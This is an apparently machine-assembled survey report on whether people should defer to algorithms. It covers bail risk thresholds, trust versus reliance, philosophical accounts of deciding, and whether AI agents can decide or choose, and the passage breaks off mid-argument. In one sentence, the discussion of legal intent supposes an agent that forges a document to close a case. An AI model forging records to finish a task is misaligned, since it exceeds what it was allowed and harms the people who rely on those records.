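# Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making: When Humans Should Defer to AI on Difficult Decisions

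## The question and its terms

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer systems to make choices about people and resources, or to advise the people who make them. An "algorithmic system" is any computer system that turns inputs into a score, a recommendation or an action. Banks use such systems to screen loan applicants, hospitals use them to identify patients for intensive care, and American courts use them to estimate which defendants will commit a crime or miss a hearing if released before trial. Writers on the subject ask whether such a system can make a decision or only produces an output that a person acts on. They also ask whether people should rely on it rather than on other people or their own judgment when a decision is difficult and important.

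### A risk score of 30 percent

Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant until his trial or keep him in jail. A computer system gives him a risk score of 30 percent. Suppose for the moment that this means a 30 percent chance that he commits a crime if she releases him, and that the figure is correct. The judge still does not know what to do, because the score does not measure how bad it would be to jail him or how bad the crime would be.

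Let D be the harm of detaining him and F the harm of a failure after release, both in the same unit. Detention causes D for certain, while release causes F with probability p, so the expected harm of release is p × F. Detention does less expected harm when p × F > D, or p > D/F. If the judge thinks a failure is four times as bad as detention (F = 4D), her threshold is 25 percent and she detains him. If she thinks it is twice as bad (F = 2D), her threshold is 50 percent and she releases him. The prediction is the same in both cases, and neither decision involves a mistake.

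In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive this rule from a more general one. They assign a value to each of four outcomes: releasing or detaining a person who would, or would not, have offended. As the risk of offending rises, the expected value of release falls linearly and that of detention rises linearly, so the two cross at a single threshold. When the only cost is detention and the only benefit is crime prevented, the threshold is the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), had combined both into one constant, the cost of detention in units of crime prevented. The rule requires that costs be the same for every defendant, that the decision-maker be risk-neutral, that resources suffice for everyone the rule selects, and that one person's case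 not alter the value of another's. Corbett-Davies and Goel offer it only as a starting point.

American law does not set the ratio. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson asked what statistical risk of future crime, if any, justifies short-term detention. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) still finds no consensus on the figure, although courts run risk assessments on more than a million defendants a year. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the ratio by asking survey respondents how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a given crime. The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. By that measure, D equals F when a month's detention would prevent one aggravated assault, so the threshold is 100 percent.

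Answers about imagined misfortunes may be unreliable, although people who had been in jail or had suffered a crime answered much like the other respondents. Even if the median respondent overrated the harm of a month in jail fourfold, the threshold would fall only to 25 percent. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of one widely used tool in which the highest-risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of re-arrest for a violent offence within a month.

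The meaning of a 30 percent risk also depends on the outcome being predicted. By Pollanen's figures, 20 to 30 percent of defendants are re-arrested for any offence before trial and 2 to 5 percent for a violent one. A 30 percent chance of any re-arrest is fairly ordinary, while a 30 percent chance of violent re-arrest is at least six times the usual rate. F also changes with the outcome, since the failure may be a shoplifting or a stabbing. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that black defendants pose. In Chicago Booth Review's *Do We Trust A.I. to Make the Right Decisions?* (2023), the Chicago researcher Sendhil Mullainathan advises anyone who builds such a system to ask first how the outcome in the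 data differs from the outcome that matters.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines a further gap between predicting risk and making a decision. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, whereas the judge has to compare what will happen under each option. The difference is small for jail, at least while the defendant is inside, but large for cash bail, which is money a defendant must post to go free. If bail imposes a burden B, a crime does harm F, and bail lowers the chance of a crime from p to q, then bail is worth imposing only when (p − q) × F exceeds B. For a defendant whose risk falls from 30 to 20 percent, the benefit comes only from the ten-point reduction. The paper distinguishes people who would stay out of trouble either way, people whom bail would keep from crime, people whom bail would push into it, and people who would offend regardless.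 A judge can't tell from a high score whether bail would restrain a defendant or have no effect.

A prediction is a judgment about what is true, while a practical decision settles what to do by forming an intention to do it. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2017) compares an algorithm's predictions with judges' actual bail decisions. It concludes that machine learning is useful there only if the people using it are clear about how predictions lead to decisions and which good and bad effects count.

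### Kinds of system and kinds of use

The simplest algorithmic systems are fixed rules. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to their judges, assigns points based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. As Imai and colleagues explain, these scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns them into a recommendation using a framework that reflects its own values. In the version that *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes, some cases go to a separate rule. In the rest, a defendant who scores below 5 on both scales is recommended for release on a signature, without cash. The cutoff of 5, which someone had to choose, plays the same role as D/F.

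A trained classifier also assigns cases to categories or gives them probabilities, but a learning procedure sets its weights by fitting them to thousands of past cases. Nobody writes the rule in advance, and if the model is complex, people may be unable to work out the rule even after training. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text, and an agent is a language model that can use other software to search files, send messages or carry out transactions over many steps. An agent given the defendant's file could write a recommendation with reasons, and if it had access to the court's computers, it could also issue the order. One can find where people fixed the trade-off between liberty and safety in the Public Safety Assessment, but an agent may weigh the two inside the model without anyone having set a value for either.

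How people use a system is separate from how it works. In decision support, the system advises and a human has the final say. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes this as handing over one part of the judge's task, the numerical estimate of risk. Judges can reject the advice. In the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analyse, they imposed cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 46.1 percent of the cases where they saw the tool's output. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without a human deciding the case. The same point system would make automated decisions if a court's computer released everyone under the cut-off without a judge's review. Some uses fall between the two, as when a judge formally has the final say but signs every recommendation without reading it.

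### Reliance, trust and deference

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the expectation that it will perform well, as people do with bridges, clocks and bus drivers. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust also involves depending on the other's good will. People who trust, she wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that much of the later literature mentions only betrayal, which makes trust sound more solemn than it does in Baier's account.

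Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, doubts that anyone can trust a computer, and argues against a European Commission expert group that had called for trustworthy AI. He grants that people can have confidence in a system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. In his view, though, trust also involves expecting the other party to act from good will, or from a commitment it can be held responsible for, and present AI has neither feelings nor responsibility. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the law. They can rely on him to behave well, but he cannot betray their trust because they never placed any in him. Ryan also worries that talk of trusting the program draws attention away from the people and organisations that build and use it, who are the ones that can deserve trust or blame.

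Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply to a similar argument by the philosopher Fei Song. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that anything with a function is subject to norms. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood. They borrow Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others may well predict sandwiches tomorrow, but they have no claim to them and no right to feel betrayed if none appear. On this reading, trust differs from reliance because it involves the belief that the other ought to perform, and an AI system with a function warrants that belief. Kelp and Simion add that people often speak of trusting their own car and distrusting a neighbour's run-down one, which would be a mistake under the good-will theory.

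The reply shows that a system can fall short of a standard. It does less to show that the system owes anyone anything. When a patient's heart fails, it has malfunctioned, but the patient has no complaint against it. Whichever side is right, the account is useful because it ties trustworthiness to a specific task. A critic, J. Adam Carter, suggested to Kelp and Simion that YouTube's recommender might perfectly fulfill its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. They answered that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but that this wouldn't show it was trustworthy at anything else. By the same reasoning, a risk score could be trustworthy at forecasting re-arrest without being trustworthy at deciding whom to jail.

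Many authors use "trust" to mean only reliance. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) argues that a sound inductive basis can make it appropriate to trust a system that nobody can explain. The basis it offers is a record of past performance, which supports reliance by the sandwich test.

A person defers when she adopts another's verdict because it is theirs, even if her own reasoning favors a different one. Suppose the judge for whom F = 4D, and whose threshold is therefore 25 percent, would have put the risk at 15 percent from the file alone, but the score is 30. She might treat the score as further evidence and raise her estimate to 20. She has then relied on the score without deferring to it, and she still chooses release. If she replaces her 15 with 30, she defers on the facts and chooses detention, though by her own weighing of liberty against safety. If she chooses detention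 because the printout recommends it, she defers on what to do, and she also adopts whatever ratio of D to F its makers built in. The argument for deferring on the facts can be strong in a case where the argument for deferring on the action is weak.

### What makes a decision difficult

Some decisions are difficult because the facts are uncertain. A judge, for example, cannot know what a defendant will do. Better data or a better model may reduce her uncertainty, and algorithmic systems are most obviously useful for decisions of this kind.

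Others are difficult because people dispute the values. Two judges can agree on the 30 percent and on everything else in the file, yet disagree about whether a failure is twice or four times as bad as detention. More facts about the defendant will not settle that disagreement. Experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels, reported in Chicago Booth Review, suggest that the public is uneasy about algorithms making this kind of decision, because people expect an algorithm to maximise a single outcome and want a human to weigh moral trade-offs. This is evidence about people's expectations and does not establish what a given system can do.

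A decision can also be difficult when the facts are known and nobody disagrees, because no option is best. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) describes someone choosing between life as a musician and life as an accountant. Music offers more artistic pleasure, and accounting offers more financial security. The person may conclude that neither life is better overall, but that they are not equally good either. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this relation parity. If the two lives are related in this way, there is no correct answer for a more accurate system to find.

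The stakes of a decision are separate from its difficulty. A defendant with a 1 percent risk may lose months of his liberty, so the decision is grave, but it is also easy, because he should be released under every threshold worked out above. A choice between two films can be hard even when almost nothing depends on it. Kozlovski observes that people already let AI systems trade stocks, decide who gets a bank loan and drive cars, and concludes that high stakes alone cannot determine which decisions humans should keep.

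This question requires several kinds of evidence. The report starts with the philosophy of action, because whether an algorithm can decide depends on what deciding is, and then turns to experiments on language models that bear on whether anything inside them resembles deciding. It then covers the ethical case for deferring to a more reliable judge, the limits of that case when the question is moral or no option is best, and what decision-makers owe the people their decisions affect. Comparisons of accuracy can establish who predicts better, but not how to weigh the errors. Experiments on users, and then trials and records of systems in use, test whether people use good advice well. Law comes last, because legislators and courts have already reserved some decisions for humans, for reasons that draw on all the earlier topics.

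## What a decision is, in the philosophy of action

The judge in the bail example goes through several steps between reading a risk score and sending the defendant home or to jail. She considers the file and the likely consequences of release. She may conclude that detention would be best. She then comes to intend to detain him and signs an order. Philosophers of action disagree about which of these steps is the decision. They also disagree about whether the decision is something the judge does or something that happens in her once she sees which option the reasons support.

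### Deciding as forming an intention

Much of the debate starts from Alfred Mele's account in *Deciding* (2003), which treats a decision as a momentary mental action in which a person actively forms an intention to do a particular thing. The judge may deliberate for a minute or a week, but her decision takes only the moment in which she settles the matter. She forms the intention to detain in that act, rather than before or after it.

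Deciding also differs from judging what is best. In *Free Will V*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, Holton (2009) separates "deciding that" from "deciding to". The judge forms a belief when she decides that release would be best, and an intention when she decides to release the defendant. She could have the belief without the intention, like a smoker who is sure he ought to stop but has not resolved to.

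Some intentions arise without any decision. Someone who locks her office every evening intends to lock it as she takes out the key, but if she never considered leaving it open, she has not decided to lock it. Mele distinguishes passively acquiring an intention from actively forming one. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, allows that a judgment can also produce an intention passively, as when a person concludes that one option is best, has no competing motive, and comes to intend it without any further act.

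### The control problem

People hold others responsible for their decisions partly because they assume that a person controls what she decides. Joshua Shepherd shares this assumption but argues that the usual account of control makes it hard to justify.

In an ordinary action, the agent's intention determines what counts as success. When the basketball player Magic Johnson intended to shoot a hook shot, he could adjust his steps and his arm until he had shot one. On this view, control is the ability to make one's behaviour match one's intention.

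Shepherd then considers Harry Truman, who near the end of the Second World War had to choose, in Shepherd's simplified version, between dropping atomic bombs on Japan and sending American troops to invade. Just before he decided, Truman can hardly have intended to decide to drop the bombs, since a man who intends that has all but settled on dropping them. At most he intended to decide what to do. That intention fits bombing and invasion equally well, so it could not have guided him to one rather than the other. If control means matching behaviour to an intention, it is unclear how Truman controlled which option he decided on. Shepherd borrows a comparison from the philosopher Jenann Ismael, who likens deciding to following a path that one's own footsteps create, so that one can neither stray from it nor be guided by it.

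Mele (2021), in a later article also titled *Deciding*, accepts part of this. He argues that ordinary decisions are counterexamples to the thesis that people do intentionally only what they intend to do. On this view, Truman could have intentionally decided to bomb without first intending to make that decision. This doesn't answer Shepherd's question of how Truman controlled the content of his decision.

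A more demanding motive, such as a desire to decide on whatever is best, does not help much. The desire does not specify which option is best, so Truman still has to deliberate, and deliberating can change his preferences. Control also does not consist in following one's judgment of what is best. People sometimes judge one option best and decide on another, and if those decisions are intentional actions, people control them too.

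In *Intrinsic intentionality* (1986), Hugh McCann rejected the need for an earlier intention. He thought that deciding is intentional by its own nature. In a later passage that Shepherd quotes, he writes, "I intend to decide exactly as I do". This explains why nobody decides by accident, as one might knock over a glass, but it does not explain control, because whatever Truman had decided would have matched an intention that came into being with the decision. Shepherd objects that without an earlier attitude to appeal to, it becomes mysterious how that intention forms.

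### Decisions as passive outcomes

One could instead conclude that people do not control their decisions directly. Galen Strawson comes close to this in *Mental ballistics* (2003), which Wu quotes at length in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*. Strawson compares thinking to throwing a dart, where the throw is an action but the dart's arrival in the board is not. Someone who sets out to imagine a pink elephant specifies what she wants and then waits for the image. When someone deliberates, he argues, the pros and cons come to mind unbidden, and the last step from reasons to choice is a "distinctively rational reflex". Strawson thinks mental action is mainly preparation, such as turning one's mind to a problem or bringing it back when it wanders, but he allows that some decisions might involve a genuine act of commitment.

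Wayne Wu thinks this argument rules out too much. Strawson's preparations include rehearsing sentences and inferences, which involve the same automatic processes that he used to disqualify imagining and deliberating. The argument would also disqualify bodily action, since nobody chooses the exact force of her grip when she reaches for a glass.

Wu's remedy is to ask in which respects a person controls her behaviour. At any moment she could attend to many things and respond to each in many ways, and to act is to take one path through these possibilities. She controls her behaviour as an action of a given type when her intention to perform that type of action shapes the path she takes. In every other respect the behaviour is automatic. For example, a practised pianist who intends to play a certain piece controls which piece she plays, but her fingering is automatic.

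Deliberation is an action by this test, because the judge intends to settle whether to detain the defendant and that intention shapes which considerations she calls to mind. Wu then assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody can intend to decide to detain. It follows that the judge does not control deciding to detain, though she does control her deliberation. He describes the decision as "the automatic culmination of an extended action", because she has nothing further to do once she has recognised that the reasons support detention. Wu calls these matters difficult and presents his view as preliminary. His view is milder than Strawson's, because the judge could still answer for the detention as the result of a process she controlled.

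### Shepherd's solution

Shepherd defends the idea that deciding is an action by comparing it with skilled movement. In an example he takes from the philosopher Randolph Clarke, Sue swivels her hips while dancing to the Grateful Dead. She had not planned the swivel, yet she does it intentionally. She has built up a repertoire of movements, and her intention to dance, together with what she hears and sees, brings out one of them at a suitable moment. An intention that leaves the details open can therefore control a specific movement if the dancer has the skill and pays attention.

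Deliberators have a repertoire too, which includes imagining an outcome, comparing options and trying out a hypothesis. They use it to search for constraints, by which Shepherd means anything that would count for or against an option if it came to mind. In his example, Dave is choosing a carton of milk. He wants the taste of whole milk, but he also wants to lose weight and once promised his wife to stop buying it. If he forgets the promise, he may later think he deliberated badly. So deliberation has standards of success even though Dave does not start out intending to buy a particular carton.

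Shepherd argues that forming an intention is one more operation in the repertoire. People can perform it at will, for instance when they realise that time has run out. They do so when they recognise some indication that a particular plan is the one to settle on. Shepherd thinks that this recognition requires attention to the plan or to a reason for it, and that the decision takes its content from what the person recognises. The intention to decide what to do starts the act but doesn't specify which plan to adopt, and attention supplies that content.

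On this account, Truman intends to decide between bombing and invasion. He imagines each, compares the deaths on either side and thinks of whatever else bears on the choice. While he is considering the plan to bomb, something about it seems to him sufficient reason to stop deliberating, and he forms the intention to carry it out. He never intended in advance to decide on bombing, but he still exercises control, much as Sue does when she swivels her hips.

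Shepherd supports the comparison between mental and bodily control with studies of neurofeedback, in which participants saw or heard a signal of their own brain activity. They quickly learned to alter that activity at will, including the firing rates of neurons in the medial temporal cortex. The results make it more plausible that people can steer their mental operations, but they do not show that forming an intention is one of the operations they can steer, which Strawson and Wu question.

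Shepherd also points out that Strawson already accepts some mental actions during deliberation and so needs a special reason to exclude the final step. Wu's suggestion that nothing remains to be done would be such a reason. If the judge sees that detention is right and the intention simply follows, Wu's description fits at least as well as Shepherd's. The case for an act of deciding is stronger when a person has finished considering the matter and still has to settle it.

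### Unsettledness and choice without a verdict

On the philosopher E. J. Coffman's account of deciding, a person decides to do something only if, just beforehand, she felt unsettled about whether to do it. Unsettledness is a mental state with a felt quality and is about particular options, so a rock is not unsettled even though it has not settled what to do. Information alone need not remove this state. The judge might learn the defendant's exact risk and still be unsettled about whether to detain him.

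Coffman uses the condition against a case of Mele's, in which Al decides a minute before noon to toss a coin at noon and does not reopen the question. Mele thinks Al could still make a new decision at noon, without any earlier intention that would make that decision intentional. Coffman replies that this is impossible. Al might lose his intention to toss the coin and acquire an intention to hold on to it, but he would acquire it passively, because he never became unsettled about whether to toss it.

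Coffman does not require the earlier intention to be about deciding. A toddler can decide between an apple and a banana before she has the concept of a decision, which children typically acquire between four and six. It is enough that she intends to eat one or the other. If Coffman is right, deciding does not require an intention as sophisticated as Shepherd's intention to decide what to do.

In *The Act of Choice*, Holton argues that once the question of what to do has arisen, choosing is typically both necessary and sufficient for moving to action. On his account, people often cannot rank their options even after deliberating, because they lack the information or the time. They may think that one of several good options is probably the best without being able to tell which. They still have to act, and they form an intention by choosing. If people always worked out which option was best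 and then intended it, a separate capacity for choice would be a liability, since its only effect would be to let them depart from their own judgment.

Holton argues that believing an option is good enough only makes it eligible, and several options may be eligible at once. This is his reply to a possible objection, that a person in this position takes the first option she believes is good enough, so a belief determines her choice after all. He also denies that choosing among eligible options is mere picking, a term he reserves for cases where the person knows she is using a random process. Experienced firefighters and nurses who care for newborns often choose well without any insight into how they do it.

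Holton also argues that people often judge what is best only after they have chosen. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people faced with a set of identical objects tended to judge the right-most one the best. Holton finds it more plausible that they first chose that object and then inferred that it must be superior, though the result is also consistent with a brute tendency to judge the right-most object best. He settles for the weaker claim that choices and judgments influence each other. When an option appeals to someone, she imagines acting on it, which shifts her judgment and makes the option more or less appealing.

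This helps Shepherd, because a person who cannot tell which option is best has not recognised a decisive reason, so Wu's claim that nothing remains for her to do does not directly apply. Wu could still say that some unconscious process determines the choice and that the intention follows automatically. Holton grants that unconscious beliefs may play a role in some of his cases. The dispute over the last step remains open, though Wu and Shepherd agree that the deliberation before it is an action guided by an intention to settle what to do.

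Burnston's *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* raises a different doubt, about the intention itself. It questions the common picture in which a reasoning system produces an intention and the motor system carries it out. Burnston favours models in which possible actions compete in the brain's perceptual and motor systems until one wins. To a thirsty person, for example, drinking from a water jug becomes more salient than other possible actions. Explicit reasoning biases the competition without determining its outcome. In the kind of experiment he cites, people might learn that pulling a lever makes a light flash. Later they respond faster when the flash is their signal to pull the lever than when it is their signal to do something else. This shows that perception can prime an action, but it falls far short of explaining a choice like Truman's. Neuroscientists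 also find traces of goals, plans and rules in many brain areas and at many times before an action, which is a more serious difficulty for Mele's view of a decision as a momentary act. Burnston thinks that several different states each perform part of the role philosophers assign to intentions, but he does not conclude that intentions are unreal.

### Two thinner notions

Decision theorists can represent a choice as a function from a set of available options to a selection from that set, without settling any of these questions. In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's version, which Shepherd discusses, a person has a set M of motivating reasons, which are considerations that can affect her preferences when they apply to an option. A weighing relation ranks combinations of these considerations. M and the weighing relation together determine her preference order, which determines a choice function,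 C.

Suppose Dave at first considers only taste and his weight, and taste matters more to him. Then C({whole, skim}) = whole. Remembering his promise adds it to M. If the promise and his weight together matter more to him than taste, then C({whole, skim}) = skim. The function C has changed because his reasons have changed, though he still weighs reasons in the same way.

The function represents how Dave would choose. It does not imply that he feels torn, forms an intention or performs any act at the moment of choice. The rule from the bail example, to detain when p > D/F, likewise assigns "detain" or "release" to every level of risk, and a printed table could implement it.

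Institutions also need a decision to produce a result that other people can act on. The computer scientist Jan Bergstra centres his definition on this. In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012), he defines a decision as an act that an agent performs in a specified role, with explicit intentions and an expectation of how the act will serve them. The act produces a tangible piece of information, which others may then put into effect. Signing a contract to buy a car is one of his examples. A court's ruling fits the definition closely. When a judge signs a detention order, the jail's staff hold the defendant because of that order.

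Decisions in this sense are rare, and Bergstra concedes that his definition is exotic. A driver who brakes at a red light has chosen what to do, but has produced no record for anyone else to act on. Bergstra calls this kind of choice "action determination". He also doubts that large groups of people can take decisions, because he doubts that they can have intentions or expectations.

A person can decide in Mele's sense without deciding in Bergstra's. Suppose the judge makes up her mind on Sunday evening to detain the defendant and falls ill before the court opens. She has formed the intention, but she has issued no ruling for the jail to act on. If she instead signs the detention order as part of a stack she hasn't read, the jail holds the defendant even though she never formed an intention about him. Her signature has the institutional effect of a decision, but it doesn't meet Bergstra's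 full definition either, because she had no expectation of what this order would achieve.

### The conditions

| Condition | Accounts that require it |
|---|---|
| One of the available options is selected | All; the choice function requires nothing more |
| The agent comes to intend the selected option | Mele, Shepherd, McCann, Coffman, Holton, Strawson, Wu |
| The agent forms that intention actively | Mele, Shepherd, McCann, Coffman, Holton; Wu denies it, as does Strawson for most decisions |
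| An earlier intention helps to make the decision intentional | Shepherd (an intention to decide what to do), Coffman (not necessarily one about deciding), Mele (in ordinary cases); McCann denies it |
| The question of what to do is open beforehand | Shepherd, Holton, and Coffman, who adds that the agent must feel unsettled |
| The agent attends to the chosen plan or to a reason for it | Shepherd |
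| The agent acts in a role, with explicit aims and expectations, and produces a record that others can put into effect | Bergstra |

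## Whether an algorithm can make a decision

Suppose a court stops asking a judge to review each bail case and lets a computer release or detain defendants instead. The computer could run a points-based score with a cut-off, a trained classifier or a language-model agent, and the jail would act on the output of any of the three. The score and the classifier do not meet the conditions that philosophers of action set for making a decision, though people would naturally say that the computer decided the case whichever system it ran. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether the agent meets those conditions.

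### A points-based score

A program that released everyone who scored below 5 on both scales of the Public Safety Assessment would implement a choice function, because it would select one of the available options, but it would do almost nothing else that deciding requires. It would have no goal of releasing anyone, and whether to release a person would never be an open question, because the rule fixes an answer for every possible pair of scores. The program would produce a record that the jail can act on, as Bergstra requires of a decision, but it would lack the aims and expectations that he also requires.

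### A trained classifier

A classifier can look more like a deliberator, especially when its parts disagree. *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* (Swanepoel and Corks, 2024) describes a common design in which several neural networks vote on the answer. If ten networks split evenly between "detain" and "release", the program applies a tie-breaking rule that its designers included. It might pick the outcome more common in the training data, compare the networks' confidence, or look for the most similar past case. If those methods fail, it might follow the network with the lowest index number or one chosen at random.

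A program resolves a tied vote by a rule that someone chose in advance, so the tie is unlike the judge's unsettled state. Swanepoel and Corks add that a classifier does not know why people are using it and cannot assess how much depends on the case. They conclude that such systems lack a hallmark of agency, which is a person's ability to create her own reason for choosing one option when she faces a tie.

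Their main example is a photograph that half the networks label "dog" and half "cat". Those networks disagree about a fact, whereas a person torn between two careers may know all the facts. In Holton's terms, a classifier can at most decide *that* a defendant is high-risk. Someone has to connect that label to a detention order before anything happens to the defendant.

### A language-model agent

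An AI agent can do more of the judge's work. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes systems that break a broad objective, such as managing a meeting, into smaller tasks, such as scheduling the participants and setting an agenda. An agent assigned a bail case could look up the defendant's record, check whether a supervision programme has a free place, compare the options and file an order.

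Whether the agent intends to release the defendant depends on what an intention is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes an intention as a commitment to a course of action that constrains later deliberation. This suggests testing what the agent does after it adopts a plan, at the fourth step, to release the defendant under supervision. If it then looks for a supervisor, drops options that conflict with release, and reconsiders only if it learns something relevant, it has a state that functions as an intention. If a trivial change of wording in the next document switches its plan to detention, it probably had no such state.

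*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) applies a similar approach to criminal law and assumes that intent does not require a human brain. Designers give a learning system its objective, but the system learns the means. In English law, people intend the means they adopt as well as the end. A court held that a man who bribed a mayor had intended to corrupt an official, even though his aim was to expose corruption. By that standard, an agent that forged a document to close a case would have intended the forgery. Ashton points out that investigators can inspect an algorithm's forecasts but not a defendant's mind, though some learning systems do not forecast the effects of their actions.

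Shepherd also holds that decisions grow out of deliberation. Following the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, he requires that a deliberator be able to recombine its representations into new thoughts without a direct prompt from its surroundings. He adds that deliberation must aim at solving a practical problem, since a system that called up and combined representations at random would only be mind-wandering. A language-model agent can write pages of reasoning about a case, but only experiments can show whether that reasoning guides its choice or comes after the choice is already fixed.

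A model's description of its own decisions is weak evidence of how it works. In an example from *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), someone asked a chatbot how it makes judgment calls with incomplete information. It answered that it relies on facts, experience, intuition and common sense, and monitors the situation afterwards. A chatbot answering a single question has no situation to monitor. The answer describes how people make decisions, as one would expect from a program trained on human writing.

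| Condition | Points-based score | Trained classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects an available option | Meets | Meets, once someone attaches an action to each label | Meets |
| Intends the selected option | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Forms that intention actively | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Has an earlier intention that helps make the decision intentional | Fails | Fails | Disputed; its instructions give it a task, which may not amount to an intention |
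| The question is open beforehand | Fails | Fails; a tied vote triggers a preset rule | Disputed; on Coffman's account it must also feel unsettled |
| Attends to the chosen plan or to a reason for it | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Acts in a role, with explicit aims and expectations, and produces a usable record | Record only | Record only | Record; the rest is disputed |

### List's case that an AI system can choose

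In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List argues that some AI systems may make real choices. He sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning it acts towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning it could take more than one course of action. It must also have causal control, meaning its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

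List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour has to assume that it does. He adapts this test from Daniel Dennett, who held that something is an intentional system if people can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. For List, the success of such an explanation is evidence that a system is an agent, but it isn't what makes the system one. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and he thinks there can be similar grounds for believing that a system has goals.

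List ascribes choice to a system only where doing so explains its behavior clearly better than any alternative. This test rules out simple programs. A function from each position to the next explains a chess computer's play just as well as the claim that it chooses the move it thinks best. A thermostat and the points-based score can also be explained just as well without ascribing choice. List thinks a system could qualify if it were too complex to explain in practice without referring to beliefs and goals.

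Complexity is not enough, however. Nobody can follow every weight in a large classifier, but we can explain its output without mentioning goals, by saying that the new case resembles past cases with the same label. An agent that finds a new route when its first is blocked is harder to explain this way. Suppose the supervision programme is full and the agent contacts a second one. A goal of arranging supervision explains both attempts and predicts that the agent will try a third if the second is also full.

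Language models might have states that work as beliefs even if, as a critic might say, they only produce statistically likely text. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that training might produce such states because accurate beliefs could help a model predict text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found internal representations of places and dates in language models. Their finding is better evidence for beliefs than for desires, because a model may represent a place without wanting to go there.

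### How a deterministic program can have alternatives

*Judging Computation* quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who denied in 1976 that computers exercise judgment, because their logical process "could have only one outcome". List replies that whether a system has alternatives depends on the level at which one describes it.

A micro-state is the agent's complete state, down to every number in the computer's memory. Suppose that the program always goes from micro-state x₁ to release and from micro-state x₂ to detention. One can also describe the agent as one would describe a person, by saying that it puts the defendant's risk at 30 percent, aims to keep harm low and has not yet settled on an order. This description defines a macro-state, M. If both x₁ and x₂ fit it, then release and detention are both possible given M, even though each micro-state allows only one of them.

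If a function f takes each micro-state to the next, the outcomes possible from a macro-state M are those that f(x) gives for every micro-state x that fits M. There can be several, even though f is deterministic. List holds that the alternatives at the level of M are the ones that matter for choice, because explanations by beliefs and goals apply at that level and presuppose that the agent has options. He says the same about people, whose brains may also be deterministic.

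A coin toss is also open in this sense. The description "a coin spinning in the air" fits some micro-states that end in heads and others that end in tails, but the coin does not choose. List's case therefore rests on his other two conditions, agency and control. For control, he requires that the agent would not have filed the release order without intending to release, and that it would also have filed one in similar circumstances with that intention. A coin has no state that plays the role of the intention. Engineers could look for such a state in an agent by altering a candidate and checking whether the agent's orders change.

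An agent that passed would have free will by List's definition, but it might still not decide in Mele's sense, because List allows an agent to evaluate its options in a "fast and instinctive" way and does not require a separate act of forming an intention. List also does not require consciousness. He does not think that free will is enough to make an agent morally responsible, since great apes probably have free will but not moral responsibility.

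### Keshet's argument against

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, reaches the opposite conclusion about free will in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026). His argument concerns transformer-based systems, a class that includes most language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
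3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

To support the first premise, Keshet compares a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed himself to anything, and only he can be blamed. The second premise concerns what commitment involves. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has promised and can tell whether she has kept it. The third premise requires only that she acts for reasons and that the action is hers, not that she is exempt from the laws of nature.

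Intentionality, in this debate, means being about something. A person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog. The thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Its intentionality is derived, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's.

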